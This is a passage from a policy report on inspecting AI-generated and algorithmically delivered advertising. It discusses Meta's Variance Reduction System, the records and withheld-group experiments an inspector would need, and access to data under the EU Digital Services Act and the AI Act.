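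The result was much weaker for credit and employment advertisements, to which Meta extended VRS voluntarily and without agreed targets. When the researchers declared the hair product to be a housing advertisement, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it to be a credit or employment advertisement, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. The researchers tested only one advertisement, three times in each category, so the test needs repeating, but it suggests that Meta corrected delivery less where no court oversaw it.

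If the lender ran its campaign in the United States, it would have to declare the campaign as a financial product, a rule that Meta's *Ads and Commerce* dates to January 2025. But even a perfect VRS would do little for the borrower, because it measures sex and race and cannot detect whether an advertisement is true.

An inspector could apply the same formula to debt. In the earlier example, people in arrears made up 5% of the original audience and 60% of the new one, a variance of 55%. A variance that large would be a good reason to read the advertisements, but forcing it down to 10% would make no sense, since a loan for paying off debts is meant for people who have debts. Mashayekhi (2023), a paper by Meta researchers, notes that even experts struggle to define fairness in a particular setting. Using the variance as a warning requires less agreement on that definition than setting a target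 for it.

Court oversight of VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer, and it is unclear whether the system still works as it did. A similar case may also be harder to bring now. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) says the Trump administration is moving to abolish a 50-year-old standard for enforcing civil rights. This appears to be *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Software that skews ad delivery by itself is a clear example of such a practice. Fourteen state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing the protections.

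### The records an inspector would need

Guidehouse could check Meta because the settlement had specified in advance what Meta would measure. An inspector of the loan campaign would need more than shares of impressions:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The objective and the instructions given to the model | Whether the software pursued clicks, applications or repaid loans, and whether anyone told it to be accurate |
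| Every draft, including those a filter rejected | How often the tool promises an end to debt collection |
| Each impression, with its variant, time and model version | When the false variants began to spread, and under which version of the software |
| The scores of the winning advertisement and the runner-up | Why the borrower saw the loan and her neighbour saw shoes |
| Who was randomly excluded from the campaign | What would have happened without it |

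Each variant needs an identifier that both companies keep, because the vendor has the drafts and the platform has the records of impressions. Without a shared identifier, the inspector has to match texts by hand, which becomes practically impossible once the platform's software starts rewording them.

Version numbers matter because the software changes often. Baidu updates its click predictor every day, so an inspector who arrives in December can't test the September version unless someone saved it. Saving a large model every day would be expensive. Storing the scores it produced would be cheaper, but an inspector could use them only to check how the model scored people at the time, and couldn't test how it would have scored someone else.

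The platform could keep a random sample of impressions in full instead of all of them. A 1% sample of the campaign's 100,000 impressions is 1,000, and at the start about 20 of those would show a false variant. That is plenty to discover the problem but too few to prove what a particular borrower saw. To prove that, the platform would need a complete but much smaller record linking accounts to variant numbers. Amazon's duty to save its sign-up screens covers neither the sample nor this record.

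### Comparing people with and without the campaign

Logs can show that 62% of the impressions contained a false claim, but they can't show what the claim did to anyone. People in arrears lose court cases whether or not they see an advertisement. To separate the campaign's effect from what would have happened anyway, the platform has to run the campaign as a lift test, withholding it from a random group. The harm is then

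extra losses = people shown the campaign × (loss rate among them − loss rate in the withheld group).

Suppose that 2% of the people the software picks would lose an avoidable court case within a year even without the campaign. Under the earlier assumptions, the campaign in its worst state causes 37 more losses per 100,000 people who each see one impression. With 100,000 people in each group, the inspector would expect 2,037 losses in the group that sees the campaign and 2,000 in the group that doesn't.

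She could not conclude anything from that. Two groups of this size typically differ by about 63 losses through chance alone, so the 95% interval for the campaign's effect would run from about 86 losses prevented to 160 caused. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, she would need about 2.3 million people in each group, or 23 campaigns this size.

The lender could measure the campaign's effect on sales far more easily. If 0.5% of the people shown the campaign apply for the loan and 0.1% of the withheld group do, about 2,900 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. A company can therefore run a sound experiment that shows its advertising works but is hundreds of times too small to detect that it hurts people.

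Good records reduce the number of people the inspector needs. If the platform has recorded which variant it would have shown to each person in the withheld group, she can leave out everyone for whom it would have picked a truthful one. The harm is then 60 losses per 100,000 people instead of 37, and she needs about 870,000 people in each group, which 14 campaigns would supply. Combining that many campaigns would be feasible if one vendor's tool had written the same promise for 50 lenders.

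Platforms could also withhold a whole type of advertising from a random group of people. If they showed no debt-consolidation advertisements to 1% of Germany's 70 million adults, that group would contain 700,000 people. With 0.2% of adults losing such a case each year, comparing the group with other adults could detect a national effect of about 10,000 extra lost cases. The comparison would also show whether the advertising did more good than harm, because some people in the group would miss an honest offer of a cheaper loan.

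Neither design isolates the software's contribution. That would require a third group that sees the same 200 variants in equal shares, without optimised delivery. It would be unethical to run that group after discovering the false claims, so it would have to exist already as a routine part of the system. The withheld group would also have to exist already, because nobody can create a control group after the campaign has ended.

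The platform doesn't know who lost in court. It could give the two lists of people to a statistics office, which would match them against court records and return the number of people on each list who lost. Neither the platform nor the inspector would learn about any individual's case.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that run very large platforms and search engines to assess the *systemic risks* of their services each year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to consumer protection. They must consider how their systems for selecting and presenting advertisements affect those risks, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and lists changes to their advertising systems among the possible measures.

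In December 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements, which shows that it is prepared to enforce these duties on advertising. The difficulty with the loan campaign is that the platform decides what to measure. It could count the fraudulent advertisements it removed without checking whether its own software had shown a false promise disproportionately to people in arrears.

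Under Article 37, an independent auditor must examine each of these companies at least once a year, at the company's expense, and may demand all relevant data and access to its premises. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The companies have published these reports since late 2024. An auditor can establish that a platform labels its advertisements and keeps the required archive, because the Act spells out those duties. Judging whether the platform has reduced a risk enough is much harder when no law or agreement defines how much is enough. Guidehouse's reports cover far less, but anyone can check their result by comparing two figures, 85.5% and 81.0%.

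Since 29 October 2025, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can use Article 40 to request data that the public can't see, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The Commission's rules for such requests give examples that apply closely to advertising, including data on individuals' exposure to content, data on ad targeting and profiling, and the results of platforms' own A/B tests. With the exposure data, a researcher could find out how many people saw the false variants. With the test results, she could use withheld groups that the platform had already set up for its advertisers.

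The process is slow because the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for many of the largest platforms, must approve each request before the platform releases any data. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. By the time a study of the September campaign appeared, the lender would have moved on to other advertisements, so this route is better for studying how delivery systems behave in general than for stopping a particular falsehood.

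The Commission has the strongest powers. It can inspect a very large platform's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms, order access to its databases and make it retain documents. These powers would cover every record in the table that the platform holds, but they apply only to records and experiments that already exist. No provision plainly obliges a platform to set up a withheld group, although a platform could promise one in a binding commitment, as TikTok did when it promised to improve its archive. The powers also do not make the vendor or the lender a regulated platform, so the Commission might be unable to obtain the rejected drafts.

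### Access under the AI Act

The AI Act does cover the vendor. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and technical information about any AI system within the Act's scope, inspect business premises and obtain product samples to test. An authority could therefore subscribe to the lender's tool, use it to generate 10,000 loan advertisements and count the false promises. This may be the cheapest useful inspection under any of these laws, and it doesn't require the vendor's cooperation.

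The more intrusive powers apply only to high-risk systems. Authorities can get full access to the data a provider used to train and test such a system. They can also demand its source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers must normally keep the logs for at least six months. These rules start to apply in December 2027 and should then help an inspector investigate the haulage firm's job advertisement.

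They will not help with the loan campaign, because it is not high-risk. An authority can ask the vendor for a log of drafts, but the vendor may never have kept one. Even six months of logs would often be too little, since a borrower who saw the advertisement in September may not lose her case until the following summer.

### Testing a pipeline on simulated customers

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to measure commercial influence directly. Both concern AI assistants that talk to people, so they only partly apply to advertisements.

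Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define the influence of a commercial intervention as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it)

This is the same subtraction as in the withheld-group experiment. They argue that it gets harder as the influence becomes less visible, from naming a product, to framing a whole category favourably, to steering what people do and eventually what they want. For an assistant, the version without the influence is fairly clear, since the model can answer the same question with no advertiser involved. A loan advertisement has no such version, so the inspector has to choose a baseline, such as a plain statement of the rate, the term and the total cost, and the measured influence depends on that choice.

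*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) presents a working test for travel assistants that earn commission. One model is told that the seller earns a margin and writes a message recommending a trip to a simulated traveller. A second model reads the message and rates how suitable, trustworthy and risky the trip seems, and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed formula turns those ratings into acceptance or refusal. Liu then repeats the test with the same traveller and trip, but replaces the message with a bare factual description.

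With one model as the reader, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs (p = 0.003). With another, the rise was 3.5 points, or five travellers, which was too few to rule out chance. When Liu extended the second test to 270 pairs, eight travellers changed their decision, all towards accepting (p = 0.008). Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the travellers in the 143 cases were already close to accepting. The comparison also can't separate the commission's influence from that of ordinary sales language, since the factual description contains neither.

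Liu's criticism of sales tests is more useful here than the numbers. When a message persuades someone to book a trip, the company's A/B test records the same success whether or not the trip suits them. The lender's report has the same defect.

An inspector could adapt the method by showing simulated borrowers the tool's advertisements and asking them whether creditors can still phone after they apply. She could then feed their clicks into a copy of the delivery loop and see which variants it showed most after four rounds. This would test the writing and the delivery together before any real person saw an advertisement. The test would not estimate harm, because simulated borrowers do not receive court letters that they might ignore, and they may not click as people in debt do. But a vendor could run it overnight for every new version of its tool.

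### Objections to inspection

Platforms object that their delivery models are trade secrets. The Digital Services Act lets a platform ask a regulator to amend a researcher's data request if granting it would seriously endanger confidential information, and authorities under both Acts have duties of confidentiality. Judging by VRS, the conflict seems smaller than companies make it sound. Meta published the variance formula, its targets and a technical paper, *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), while keeping most details of the bid-adjusting model to itself. An inspector checking whether false variants gained impressions needs the impression counts, and a competitor could not rebuild a delivery system from those.

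The conflict with privacy is more serious. An archive of who saw which loan advertisement is close to a list of people in debt, and it could leak. Removing names and adding noise reduces the danger but weakens the inspection, as Guidehouse found with small advertisements. Short retention periods protect people from leaks but destroy the evidence they would need against the lender. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the detailed records encrypted at the platform, let inspectors run calculations on them there, and release only totals.

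The objection about cost is partly right for small firms. A lender with 100,000 impressions would lose customers by keeping a withheld group and could not learn anything about harm from it. It makes more sense to require the withheld group of the platform, which can pool many advertisers, and the log of drafts of the vendor. If 200 drafts and their instructions take up 100 megabytes, storing them costs almost nothing.

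Finally, critics of the audits doubt that a company will choose a strict auditor and pay it to find fault. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. To limit this conflict of interest, the Digital Services Act bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services, caps an auditor's engagement at ten consecutive years and forbids fees that depend on the result. Auditors still have an interest in being rehired the next year. Regulators could instead choose the auditor and recover the cost from the platform, much as the Commission already charges very large platforms a fee for supervising them.

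However, independence would not have been enough in Meta's case. Guidehouse checked what the agreement required, and the agreement did not mention cost or the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues discovered both effects with ordinary advertiser accounts and a budget of $20 per advertisement.
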